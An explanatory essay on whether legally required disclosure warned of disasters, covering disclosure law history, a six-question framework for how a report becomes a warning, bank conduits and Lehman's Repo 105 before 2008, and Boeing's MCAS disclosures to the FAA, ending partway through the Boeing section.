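# Did mandated disclosure warn of industrial and financial crises?

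## What mandated disclosure is and how a report becomes a warning

Mandated disclosure is information that a law or regulation requires an organisation to give to the public or an authority. Such rules require listed companies to publish their accounts, chemical plants to list the substances they store, and food makers to print the fat and sugar content on the packet. The organisation that reports is the filer, and the authority, market or public that receives the report is the recipient.

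Mandated disclosure is more than a century old. In the United States, the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 made producers list the ingredients of foods that they shipped between states. In 1913 the lawyer Louis Brandeis argued that companies should have to publish their profits and losses so that insiders could not deceive investors, and called sunlight the best of disinfectants. President Roosevelt quoted him twenty years later, after the crash of 1929, and Congress passed the securities acts of 1933 and 1934, which are still the core of American company reporting. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) tells this history as part of a study of eighteen disclosure policies. Many of the later policies also followed a disaster or scandal, such as the gas leak in Bhopal, an outbreak of disease from Milwaukee's tap water, or the collapse of the energy trader Enron. Legislators who write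 a reporting duty after a disaster can draw on what they know about it, but they have to guess what the next one will be.

### Who receives the report

Some reports are public, and the standard example is a listed company's annual accounts. A regulator polices their accuracy, but investors and lenders are supposed to respond to them, by selling shares or refusing credit. Economists call this pressure market discipline.

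Other reports go to a regulator in confidence. Certain advisers to private funds, including hedge funds, file Form PF with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. According to the SEC's *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2026), the latest amendments to the form should help the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which watches for threats to the whole financial system. Confidentiality keeps a fund's positions from its competitors and avoids publicizing a weakness that might start a rush to withdraw money. But if the regulator overlooks something, no outsider can catch it. Such forms also change slowly. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, adopted the amendments in February 2024. In a later rule under the same title, the two agencies postponed the compliance date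 to July 2027.

A third group of reports goes to local emergency bodies. In the United States, the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 requires these reports. Congress passed it after a toxic gas release killed at least 3,700 people in Bhopal, India, in 1984 and a sister plant in West Virginia had a smaller release the next year. The EPA's *Guide to the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act* (2025) explains that a plant holding hazardous chemicals above a threshold (10,000 pounds for most, 500 pounds or less for the most dangerous) must send an inventory every year to a state commission, a local planning committee and the fire department. The inventory lists each chemical, the range its amount falls in, and where and how it is stored. If a dangerous release happens, the plant must notify the state and local bodies at once, usually by telephone. The committee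 uses this information to plan evacuation routes, alarms and training, but it is not responsible for judging whether a tank is sound. The same act also informs the public through the Toxics Release Inventory, a free database of what factories emit.

Voluntary reports differ from all of these because no law requires them. Since 1976 pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to send confidential accounts of close calls to a system run by NASA. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, also from NASA, puts the total at more than 2 million. The aviation regulator, the FAA, pays for the system and grants limited immunity to people who use it. The system was meant to help warnings reach pilots at other airlines. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a United Airlines crew narrowly missed a mountaintop in Virginia and told their company, which cautioned its own pilots but had no channel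 for telling other airlines. A TWA aircraft later crashed into the same mountain.

Voluntary disclosure can reveal a hazard that no rule-maker had thought of. But firms don't have to volunteer anything and have obvious reasons to keep quiet, so their silence doesn't show that there is no hazard. Fung and his co-authors open their book with such a case. Ford and the tyre maker Bridgestone/Firestone both knew of a pattern of fatal accidents in which treads separated and top-heavy vehicles rolled over. Drivers learned of it in February 2000 from a Houston television station. The recall of 6.5 million tyres came six months later, and the final death count was 271.

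### What disclosure laws are for

Legislators want several things from disclosure, often in the same statute. They want buyers to choose better, managers to behave better because they will have to publish a figure, and authorities to have the facts they need for planning and enforcement. Sometimes they also hope for a warning, meaning that somebody will see trouble in a report before it becomes a disaster.

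Evidence that a law achieves one of these aims is only weak evidence that it achieves the others. After the tyre scandal, Congress required rollover ratings for new cars, from one star to five. In 2001 thirty models had only one or two stars; by 2005 only one did, and twenty-four had four. The ratings succeeded in informing buyers and pushing manufacturers to redesign. But a rating describes a known property of a finished design, so buyers could not have used it to detect a batch of faulty tyres.

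Public data on toxic emissions are a similar case. Some large companies announced plans to cut their releases by as much as 90 percent as soon as they had to report them, and reported pollution fell substantially over the following decade. But companies report emissions in pounds per year, so a factory's figures can improve because it halved its routine emissions, even while a storage tank rusts through.

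Company accounts show most clearly that disclosure can work without giving a warning. Fung and colleagues graded eight American disclosure policies by whether they had changed the behaviour of users and filers in the intended direction. They rated three highly effective, three moderately effective and two ineffective. Financial reporting was in the top group, with good evidence that it reduces investors' errors and lowers the cost of capital for firms that report well. Yet they also count the sudden bankruptcies of Enron and the telephone company WorldCom as failures of the same system. A reporting regime can improve thousands of ordinary investment decisions and still miss the rare firm that is about to fail, which is the one a warning needs to identify.

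### Six questions to put to every case

Information about a hazard has to pass through several people before it makes anyone safer. Suppose a company stores ammonia in a tank beside a town, and the law requires it to tell the county safety office within a day about any leak of more than 100 pounds in 24 hours. One of the tank's welded seams is corroding.

1. Did the duty cover the hazard? It did if the seam lets out 150 pounds in a day. If the seam loses 60 pounds a day for a month, the company owes no report at all, however thin the steel has become.
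2. Did the filer know of it? With a gas detector next to the tank, yes. Without one, the ammonia drifts off at night and the manager has nothing to report.
3. Did the filer report it truthfully? The manager may write "150 pounds, from the seam". The manager may also write that a gasket failed, which sounds like an afternoon's repair, or put the leak at 90 pounds and send nothing.
4. Did a recipient understand it? An engineer at the county office would see that a leaking seam probably means corroded steel. A clerk would see a form with every box filled in.
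5. Could and would that recipient act? The office may have the power to order the tank emptied, or it may only be able to update the evacuation plan. It may also have the power and hesitate, because the plant is the town's largest employer.
6. Was there time left? Emptying the tank takes ten days. If the seam bursts on the fourth, the answer to the first five questions was yes and the town has its disaster anyway.

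The first "no" is usually the most instructive because it shows what kind of remedy could have helped. A wider duty to report fixes a failure at the first question but not at the fifth, where the office already had the facts and lacked the power or will to act.

Washington's water reports failed to warn residents about lead. After an outbreak in Milwaukee made some 400,000 people ill in 1993, Congress required water authorities to report contaminants to their customers. In 2004 journalists revealed high levels of lead in the tap water of Washington and other big cities. Washington officials had known for years, while the city assured customers in its reports that their water was safe. According to Fung and his co-authors, one reason was that the reports did not cover contaminants that entered the water after it left the filtration plant, and the lead came from old pipes beyond the plant.

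A chain like this can fail often even when each step usually works. If each of six steps worked 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work only about 53 percent of the time (0.9 to the sixth power). This figure is only an illustration, because real steps are not independent, and a careless operator is likely to fail at several of them at once. Whether or not the steps are independent, the chain can never be more reliable than its least reliable step.

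### Dating a warning

The sixth question requires measuring lead time, the interval between the date on which a hazard could first be read from a report and the date of the disaster. This measure depends on how the first date is set. The strict rule used throughout is that a report counts only for what its recipient could read in it on the day it arrived.

Suppose the ammonia company files a report on March 3 about a leak of 150 pounds that it blames on a gasket. On June 9 it reports a second leak, this time from the seam, where the steel is thinner than the design allows. The tank bursts on September 20, and investigators then establish that the March leak also came from the seam. By the rule, the county had 103 days' warning, counted from June 9. The 98 days before that don't count, even though the seam was already leaking, because the company had told the office only about a bad gasket.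 The rule guards against hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once one knows it. It does not determine how alarming the June report should have looked, which depends partly on the base rate, the share of all such tanks that fail in a given period.

Old information shortens lead time further. The American chemical inventory is due on March 1 and covers the previous calendar year, so an entry about January can be fourteen months old when the fire department receives it. Drinking-water reports could be up to a year out of date, even though the mix of contaminants in the largest systems changes from week to week.

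### Many eyes or unread paper

People who favour disclosure expect it to expose hazards because investors, journalists, rivals and campaigners each have their own reasons to search a filing, and only one of them needs to find the problem. Filers know this, so the duty to disclose may change their behaviour before anyone reads the filing. The legal scholar Eric Orts, in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, adds that compiling a report can push a firm to examine itself, and that certified accounts probably reduce fraud and give private litigants and the government something to enforce. He also sees promise in the reports that the largest American financial institutions have had to make to the Federal Reserve since the 2008 crisis.

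The opposite expectation is that disclosure produces paper nobody uses. The law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) assembled the evidence for this in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*. About one person in a thousand scrolls through the standard terms of an online contract, for a median of 29 seconds. One software company hid a promise of $1,000 in its licence agreement, and nobody claimed the money until four months and 3,000 downloads later. Patients forget most of what doctors tell them about risk, even when the doctors go to great lengths to explain it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure succeeds only if legislators, filers and readers all do their parts well, and that each part is hard.

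In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of his book with Schneider, Ben-Shahar (2014) writes that disclosure may be "the most common and least successful regulatory technique in American law". He and Schneider think better drafting does not solve the problem. He gives the example of a mortgage form that an American consumer agency tested and greatly improved, but that borrowers received at signing as one of at least 50 forms. He compares attention to a common pasture, because each new mandate takes a little of it and no legislator counts the loss to other mandates.

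This is a strong case about consumers, but only part of it applies to warnings. Ben-Shahar and Schneider limit their argument to standard information that a lawmaker thinks people need in order to choose wisely. A hedge fund's confidential return or a fire department's list of chemicals is a different sort of document because it goes to professionals. A disclosure meant to protect a thousand people fails if only one of them reads it, but one reader might be enough for a warning if that reader is a bank analyst or an inspector with the power to act. Professionals can also receive more paper than they can read, and when a filing has many possible readers, each may assume that another has checked it.

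Other scholars take a position between these two. In *TMI?*, a review of the book, Bubb (2015) accepts that people seldom study disclosures but rejects the conclusion that law-makers should presume against them; he wants tests of which ones work. Fung and his co-authors think disclosure's success depends on whether the information reaches people when and where they already make a decision, in a form they can grasp. They also think disclosure suits only problems where it is acceptable for some people to end up better protected than others. They point out that lead in petrol was not such a problem, and Congress banned it instead of labelling the pumps. A plant that can destroy a neighbourhood looks more like leaded petrol than like packaged food, which is a reason to want inspectors and standards as well as reports.

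Much of this dispute is about readers, whom the fourth and fifth questions cover. Enron's investors had an earlier problem, because the company's accounts left out enormous losses. Enron kept these losses in off-balance-sheet vehicles, legally separate entities whose assets and debts did not appear in its own accounts, so investors could not have found them by reading those accounts more carefully.

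## Hazards that the rules let banks leave out of their filings before 2008

Banks and other lenders also ran vehicles like Enron's. By July 2007 these vehicles owed $1.3 trillion in short-term debt on the American market, more than the US government owed on Treasury bills. After Enron's collapse, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, had written a rule to bring such vehicles onto their sponsors' balance sheets, but the largest American banks found a way around it within a year.

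### How a bank's vehicle worked

The usual vehicle was a conduit, which a bank set up only to hold assets. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied the conduits that the rating agency Moody's covered from 2001 to 2009. A typical conduit bought mortgage securities and other loans that took three to five years to pay off, nearly all rated AAA or of similar quality. It paid for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, mostly to money market funds. This paper was an IOU due in 30 days or less, which the conduit repaid by selling new paper.

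A conduit therefore had to borrow again every few weeks, and money market funds would not have lent to it on those terms without a guarantee from the bank. Under a credit guarantee, the bank promised to repay the paper even if the conduit's assets defaulted. Under the more common liquidity guarantee, which covered 61 percent of conduit paper at the start of 2007, the bank promised to repay unless the assets were in default.

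That exception almost never mattered. Most banks defined default as a downgrade below investment grade or a delinquency rate above a set level, and ratings and delinquency rates usually change slowly. The outstanding paper had a median maturity of 28 days, so lenders who disliked the news could stop renewing and collect their money from the bank long before the guarantee lapsed.

Regulators nevertheless treated the two promises very differently. A bank had to hold capital, mostly shareholders' money, equal to roughly 8 percent of its ordinary loans and of any assets it covered with a credit guarantee. American regulators at first required no capital for a liquidity guarantee, and from 2004 they required a tenth of the full amount. Acharya and colleagues calculate that if shareholders' money costs 5 percentage points a year more than short-term debt, avoiding the 8 percent requirement saves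 a bank 0.4 percent of the assets each year. The few banks that published their conduit revenues earned about 0.1 percent, so the business would have lost money if they had needed to hold full capital. Spain and Portugal did require full capital, and their banks sponsored no conduits.

### How the assets stayed off the balance sheet

Two accounting rules determined what an American bank's balance sheet showed. The first, FAS 140, set the conditions under which a transfer of assets counted as a sale. If a bank transferred its own mortgages to a vehicle and met those conditions, it took the mortgages off its books. FAS 140 also recognized a class of passive vehicles, called qualifying special purpose entities, that the bank did not have to consolidate, so it could leave their assets and debts off its balance sheet.

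For other vehicles, including most conduits, FIN 46 determined whether a bank had to consolidate them. FASB issued the rule in January 2003 and revised it that December as FIN 46R. It looked mainly at who bore most of a vehicle's expected loss, meaning the possible losses weighted by their probabilities. A bank could avoid consolidating a vehicle even if it had guaranteed the vehicle's paper, because the expected losses on AAA assets were tiny and the bank could sell those losses to someone else.

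Suppose a conduit holds $10 billion of assets. Past data suggest that it will almost certainly lose $10 million, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion in a slump. The expected loss is about $11 million. The bank sells an outside investor a note that absorbs the first $10 million of losses. The investor bears about nine-tenths of the expected loss, so the bank no longer has to consolidate the conduit. In the slump, the investor loses $10 million and the bank loses $990 million.

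The numbers are invented, but an industry group later put the size of such notes at the same 0.1 percent of conduit assets. After Citigroup restructured two large conduits in 2003, less than $1 billion of its $93 billion in conduit assets remained on its balance sheet. By 2004 Bank of America had $45.4 billion of conduits off its balance sheet and $7.7 billion on it.

The banks disclosed these figures in their annual reports. FIN 46R required a bank with a significant interest in an unconsolidated vehicle to describe the vehicle's purpose and size in the notes to the accounts, along with the bank's maximum exposure to loss. Moody's also published a report of a few pages on each conduit, listing its sponsor, assets and guarantees. A diligent investor could have learned that Citigroup backed conduits about as large as its regulatory capital of $91 billion. It was much harder to learn how much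 the assets might lose. Even after the crisis, Acharya and colleagues found no public data on the conduits' loss rates.

### August 2007

On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest rate that conduits paid on overnight commercial paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's benchmark rate. Many lenders stopped lending to the conduits, whose outstanding paper fell from $1.3 trillion to $833 billion by December.

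The lenders lost little. Acharya and colleagues found that, by the end of 2008, conduits had defaulted on only 2.5 percent of the paper outstanding in July 2007, and that no conduit with a credit or liquidity guarantee had defaulted. The sponsors bore most of the losses. Acharya and colleagues had no data on the assets, so they assumed that the assets lost between 5 and 15 percent of their value. On that assumption, sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion and lenders lost about $2 billion to $5 billion. The split between sponsors and lenders depends much less on the assumption than the totals do.

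Shareholders seem to have noticed the risk late. Among 88 American and European banks, the shares of a bank with conduit paper equal to its equity fell 1.1 percentage points more between August 8 and 10 than those of a bank with none, and 2.3 points more over the whole month. No such pattern appeared from January to July, although mortgage defaults had been rising all year. Investors may still have read the notes and known about the guarantees, but thought, as the banks did, that AAA assets made the guarantees safe.

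### What Citigroup told investors

Citigroup also ran seven structured investment vehicles, or SIVs. A SIV resembled a conduit but also sold longer-term debt that no bank guaranteed, so outside investors were supposed to carry more of the risk. In an internal memo of September 11, 2007, Citi (2007) reported that the seven vehicles had borrowed about $85 billion on $5.7 billion of capital. Their funding had "all but dried up", and one, Sedna, would run short of cash within a week.

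The bank could let the SIVs sell their assets and close. According to the memo, the investors who had supplied the capital, many of them important customers, would then lose at least half of it. The bank could also lend the SIVs money, but its accounting staff had warned that any further one-sided support would risk forcing Citigroup to consolidate them, which the memo described as "extremely costly". The bank had no obligation to support the SIVs, and the accounting treatment depended on that remaining true, but it had strong commercial reasons to support them.

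Notes to the accounts are a poor guide to that kind of pressure because they report contracts. Shvartsman's *Citigroup Gave Its SIVs $7.6 Bln* summarized a November filing that listed $10 billion of committed funding for the SIVs, of which the bank had already provided $7.6 billion. Weeks later, in December, Citigroup took $49 billion of SIV debt onto its balance sheet, nearly five times the amount expected by any investors who had taken the $10 billion as the limit of its involvement. According to *Citi takes $49bn SIV debt onto balance sheet*, the bank explained this as a response to rating reviews and the shrinking market for the vehicles' debt.

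The bank's other hidden commitment came from collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO buys the riskier slices of many mortgage securities and issues new securities against the pool. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the report by Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, explains that rating agencies gave most of the new securities a AAA rating because they expected that mortgages in different regions would not fail together. The underwriters often kept the "super-senior" slice, which was paid first and which they considered safer than AAA.

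Citigroup funded some of its CDOs by selling commercial paper with a liquidity put, a promise to buy the paper back at full value if the market for it failed. The bank therefore still carried risk on paper it had sold. American Banker's *Citi Details ABCP CDO Exposures* (2008) reports that in December 2007 Citigroup brought onto its balance sheet about $25 billion of assets behind such paper, from CDOs written between 2003 and 2006. The bank did this without waiting for the puts to be used.

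In 2007, investors kept asking about Citigroup's exposure to subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. On July 20, July 27, October 1 and October 15, the bank told them that its investment bank's exposure was $13 billion or less, down from $24 billion at the end of 2006. According to the SEC (2010), the exposure was actually over $50 billion, because the bank had left out the super-senior slices and the liquidity puts. It disclosed them only in November, after their value had fallen. The FCIC (2010), in questions to Citigroup's lawyer, cited an internal review for the board that put the total at $55 billion: $13 billion of acknowledged exposure, $16 billion of super-senior debt and $27 billion of puts (figures are rounded).

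No accounting rule required Citigroup to give investors a partial figure, so this was a failure of truthful reporting (the third of the six questions) rather than only a gap in the rules. The SEC alleged that internal documents had included both missing categories since April, with a note that they bore little risk of default. The finance chief had a detailed briefing on the super-senior slices in early September, and the head of investor relations was warned that month that the disclosures might mislead. Citigroup paid $75 million to settle, without admitting or denying the allegations.

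The second question, whether the filer knew of the hazard, is harder to answer. HousingWire reports that Charles Prince, the chief executive until November 2007, testified that if someone had told him about $40 billion of AAA paper on a $2 trillion balance sheet, it "would not in any way have excited my attention". Prince had an interest in appearing uninformed, but his testimony fits the internal documents, which show that staff had counted the exposure correctly and misjudged the risk. A complete disclosure in July would have given investors the right total, along with the mistaken assessment that it was nearly riskless.

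### Repo 105

The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on September 15, 2008, and the court appointed the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas 2010) has more than 300 pages on a device that Lehman had used since about 2001 to make its debts look smaller on the days it reported them.

In an ordinary repurchase agreement, or repo, a bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to return the cash with interest and take the securities back on a set date. This is a secured loan, and banks normally account for it as one. The bank keeps the securities on its balance sheet, adds the cash, and records its duty to repay as a debt.

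FAS 140 let a bank count a repo as a sale if the bank had given up control of the securities. Lehman handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash, a larger margin than lenders normally asked for. It argued that it no longer controlled the securities because $100 would not pay to replace $105 of them. (For shares it handed over $108 and called the deal Repo 108.) Lehman could not find an American law firm willing to confirm that this was a true sale. It instead obtained an opinion under English law from the London firm Linklaters and had its American units pass their securities through its London subsidiary.

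Valukas illustrates the effect with a simplified balance sheet, shown here in billions of dollars. Lehman raises $50 billion, first through an ordinary repo and then through Repo 105, and each time uses the cash to repay other debts. Net leverage here is total assets minus secured loans to others, all divided by equity.

| | Start | Ordinary repo, cash received | Ordinary repo, debts repaid | Repo 105, cash received | Repo 105, debts repaid |
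|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 7.5 | 57.5 | 7.5 | 57.5 | 7.5 |
| Securities | 350 | 350 | 350 | 300 | 300 |
| Secured loans to others | 350 | 350 | 350 | 350 | 350 |
| Other assets | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Total assets | 800 | 850 | 800 | 800 | 750 |
| Reported liabilities | 773 | 823 | 773 | 773 | 723 |
| Equity | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Net leverage | 16.7 | 18.5 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 14.8 |

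When a bank uses an ordinary repo to pay off other debt, its reported liabilities stay the same because the repo is also recorded as debt. Lehman did not record its Repo 105 borrowing as debt, so using the cash to pay off other debt cut its reported liabilities by $50 billion, although it owed as much as before. The deals usually lasted seven to ten days. Once the new quarter had begun, Lehman borrowed the money to buy the securities back, and its balance sheet returned to its former size.

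Lehman used the device most heavily when investors were most worried about leverage:

| Quarter-end | Removed by Repo 105 | Reported net leverage | Without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 29, 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 31, 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, had noted that a change of 0.1 in net leverage usually counted as material, or large enough to matter to readers, and Repo 105 moved the ratio by 17 to 19 times that. It also cost more than an ordinary repo with the same securities and largely the same lenders, so it made no sense as a way to borrow. Just before the February quarter-end, one manager asked a colleague for another $2 billion of balance-sheet reductions, through Repo 105 or outright sales, and wrote, "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do it." Bart McDade, who became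 Lehman's president that June, called Repo 105 "another drug we r on".

Lehman's filings did not mention this. They stated that the firm treated repurchase agreements as financings, which was false for tens of billions of dollars of them. They mentioned sale treatment under FAS 140 only for securitization, the bundling of loans into securities. The 2006 annual report did warn that net assets at quarter-ends were, on average, 5 to 6 percent lower than their monthly average, but Lehman dropped that sentence from the 2007 report.

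Valukas also asked whether an expert could have detected Lehman's use of Repo 105. Each deal left a small derivative on the books, worth $5 for every $105 of securities, but Lehman reported these within a derivatives total of $44.6 billion. The securities came from broad categories whose balances rose and fell for many reasons, and the filings showed those balances only for the last day of each quarter. Analysts asked how Lehman was shrinking its balance sheet. The finance chief, Erin Callan, promised them "a great amount of transparency" and talked about sales of hard-to-sell assets. Rating agencies, regulators and Lehman's directors told Valukas that they had not known about Repo 105 either.

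Lehman may have broken disclosure rules even if its balance sheet followed the accounting rules. Valukas did not decide whether Repo 105 met the technical conditions of FAS 140. He argued that it made no difference, because separate SEC rules require management to discuss known commitments that could materially affect the company, and a promise to find $50 billion within days of quarter-end was surely one. He concluded that there was enough evidence to bring claims against four executives and Ernst & Young.

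### Would fuller disclosure have changed the outcome?

Disclosing Repo 105 would arguably have made little difference at Lehman, because the bank had already disclosed its leverage and property holdings. Its 2007 annual report showed total assets at about 31 times equity, and adding back the Repo 105 securities raises that only to about 32. Between November 2007 and May 2008, net leverage fell by 4.0 on the reported figures and by 3.9 on the corrected ones, so the reported improvement was mostly real.

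The securities that Lehman removed were also mainly government bonds and others that were easy to sell. Lehman had tried to include less liquid assets but could not find anyone to take them, so the commercial property, mortgages and corporate loans that worried the market stayed on the balance sheet. Readers couldn't judge whether Lehman had valued these honestly, and disclosing Repo 105 would not have helped them do so. Richard Fuld, the chief executive, told Valukas that even raising new equity would have improved the ratio without fixing the underlying problem.

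However, rating agencies, regulators and directors all told Valukas that they would have wanted to know about the practice. This testimony should be discounted somewhat, since few people would say after a bankruptcy that they'd have ignored the warning. The actions of Lehman's managers at the time are better evidence. They paid extra, quarter after quarter, to lower a ratio by less than two points, and they would hardly have done so if they had thought nobody would react to the higher one. Martin Kelly, the financial controller, warned two successive finance chiefs that the practice would damage the firm's reputation if it came out. A rating cut would have hurt Lehman immediately. The firm estimated in June 2008 that a one-notch cut would require it to post another $1.7 billion of collateral, and a two-notch cut $3.4 billion.

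Disclosing Repo 105 would most likely have brought on Lehman's crisis sooner. Lehman published its annual report on January 29, 2008, 230 days before its bankruptcy. An honest account of Repo 105 in that report might have started a run in February or forced a sale of the firm while there were still buyers, but neither would have undone the losses on property.

Conduits allow a rough test of whether disclosure mattered, because European accounting rules differed from American ones. Under the international standards that European banks adopted in the early 2000s, moving assets to a conduit did not count as a sale, so the banks had to keep the assets on their consolidated balance sheets. Most of their regulators still kept the capital exemption, and European banks went on sponsoring conduits. At the start of 2007, ABN Amro of the Netherlands had $69 billion of conduit paper against $31 billion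 of regulatory capital. Reporting the assets on the balance sheet evidently did not deter the banks or alarm their investors enough to stop the business. A full capital charge, however, kept Spanish and Portuguese banks out of it. The comparison is imperfect, because a consolidated balance sheet shows the assets but does not make it obvious that their funding could disappear within a month. Still, it suggests that the loophole in American capital rules did more harm than the one in American accounting rules.

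### What later rules closed

In June 2009 FASB issued two standards that took effect for most companies in 2010. FAS 166 amended FAS 140 and abolished the qualifying special purpose entity. FAS 167 replaced FIN 46R's calculation of expected losses with a test of control. A company had to consolidate a vehicle if it directed the activities that mattered most to the vehicle's results and also stood to bear significant losses or gains from it. A bank that managed a conduit and guaranteed its paper now had to consolidate it, and could no longer avoid doing so by selling a small note to an outsider. In January 2010 American bank regulators also withdrew the capital exemption for consolidated conduits.

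In 2011 FASB separately removed the test that Lehman had relied on for Repo 105, so handing over extra securities no longer lets a bank account for a repo as a sale. A bank can still shrink its balance sheet before a reporting date by repaying its repos and borrowing again a few days later. The balance sheet is then accurate for that day, but readers need daily averages, or a sentence like the one Lehman dropped, to learn about the rest of the quarter.

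## What Boeing told the regulator about the 737 MAX and what pilots reported

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people, after new flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Disclosure ought to work better with the FAA than with Lehman's investors, who could read only what the bank chose to publish. The FAA's engineers and test pilots can ask a manufacturer for more analysis and can refuse to let an aircraft carry passengers.

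The most detailed account is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it from an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. Its language is harsher than the Transportation Department inspector general's, but the two accounts agree on the main events.

### How a manufacturer reports to the FAA

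Before airlines can fly a new model, the FAA has to certify that its design meets the safety rules. Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the MAX as a new version of the 737, which dates from 1967. Under the Changed Product Rule, it had to show only that the changed parts, and any parts the changes affected, complied with the rules. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine aviation authorities found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule. The team also found that the rule worked well for separate changes but didn't adequately cover changes that interact with one another or with the crew.

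The work is divided into certification plans, each listing the documents, such as safety analyses, that the manufacturer must produce to show compliance. An unusual feature may also have an issue paper, which describes the problem and how to resolve it. The MAX files contain 88 issue papers, none specifically about the software that caused the trouble.

The FAA can approve a document itself or delegate the approval to the manufacturer. At Boeing, the delegated work went to authorized representatives, employees with permission to act for the FAA. According to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS in original 737*, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 plans by late 2013. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, and by March 2017 all of them.

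The FAA delegates some certification work to representatives employed by Boeing, so some of the people who disclose information to the regulator also receive it on the regulator's behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who answered reported "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure. Representatives who spotted a problem could raise it inside Boeing without telling the FAA, and in several cases no rule required them to do more.

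### A new function with an old name

Boeing built the MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The new engines were too large to hang under the 737's low wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). In a tight turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots felt the control column slacken when its resistance should have changed smoothly.

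Boeing's remedy was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack became too high, this software moved the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The MAX had two sensors that measured the angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down while the aircraft was flying normally, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected the movement.

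In May and June 2013, a group of Boeing employees discussed what to call the system. They feared that presenting it as a new function would lead to more certification work and pilot training. A complaint in the company's tracking database read "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". The group decided to use the name MCAS only inside Boeing and describe the system to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system that also moves the stabilizer. An authorized representative agreed to the plan.

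Training mattered a great deal to Boeing because it had promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 would not need simulator sessions for the MAX. If the FAA required those sessions, Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft. Southwest had ordered 200 and had options on another 191, so the total could have approached $400 million.

The House committee accepts that the description was technically correct, because MCAS was part of the speed trim system. But MCAS moved the stabilizer faster than the speed trim function did, and for a different purpose. The committee quotes the international team's finding that if FAA engineers had understood the details, they would probably have demanded an issue paper. The team concluded that this paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to pull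 the nose up. The team made this judgment after two crashes, so it may overstate how likely the FAA was to find the flaw, but it's hard to see how the engineers could have found it without the details.

### More power and an out-of-date assessment

A safety assessment classifies each failure by its effect. Under aviation guidance, a "major" failure may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a "catastrophic" one only about once in a billion. How an MCAS failure was classified depended on how quickly pilots would react. Boeing assumed they would take four seconds, in line with FAA guidance. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that Boeing's assumptions led it to give MCAS a less critical rating, which let the company avoid more complex assessments.

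Boeing had some evidence that pilots might take longer than four seconds to respond. In a simulator in November 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and called the result "catastrophic". The engineers recorded that a typical reaction took about four seconds, but they considered the test pilot's single slow response important enough to include in at least six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. Boeing found no record of sending any of these versions to the FAA, and said that it had not been required to.

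Boeing had designed the MCAS software for high-speed turns, but the MAX also failed to meet the handling requirements near a stall at low speed. On March 30, 2016, two senior managers approved a version that could also act at low speed and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more components failed.

A few hours after the managers' decision, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, emailed the FAA to ask permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. Boeing argued that MCAS operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA official who agreed thought the software was still as Boeing had first designed it. The House committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign when he wrote the email, though the timing looks damning.

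It is also unclear how much Boeing knew as a company. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer and one of the two managers who approved the redesign, told the committee's staff he had been unaware that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, and that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond. Other employees knew parts of this. In December 2015, an authorized representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could affect MCAS. In June 2016, a test pilot had trouble adjusting the stabilizer because MCAS kept moving it. An adviser to the representatives asked what faulty sensor data would do, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down at once. An engineer asked whether the repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, except that a pilot might fight the software and end up with the stabilizer badly out of position.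 The committee found no sign that anyone took these concerns to the FAA.

The inspector general found two documents that would have been more useful to the FAA than the emails. According to The Columbian, one was a failure analysis in which Boeing rated a faulty angle-of-attack sensor as potentially catastrophic but so unlikely that the risk was acceptable. In the other, a hazard assessment revised after the redesign, Boeing warned that pilots who took more than ten seconds to react might not regain control. Boeing submitted neither document to the FAA. It treated the failure analysis as internal, so the FAA had no duty to review it.

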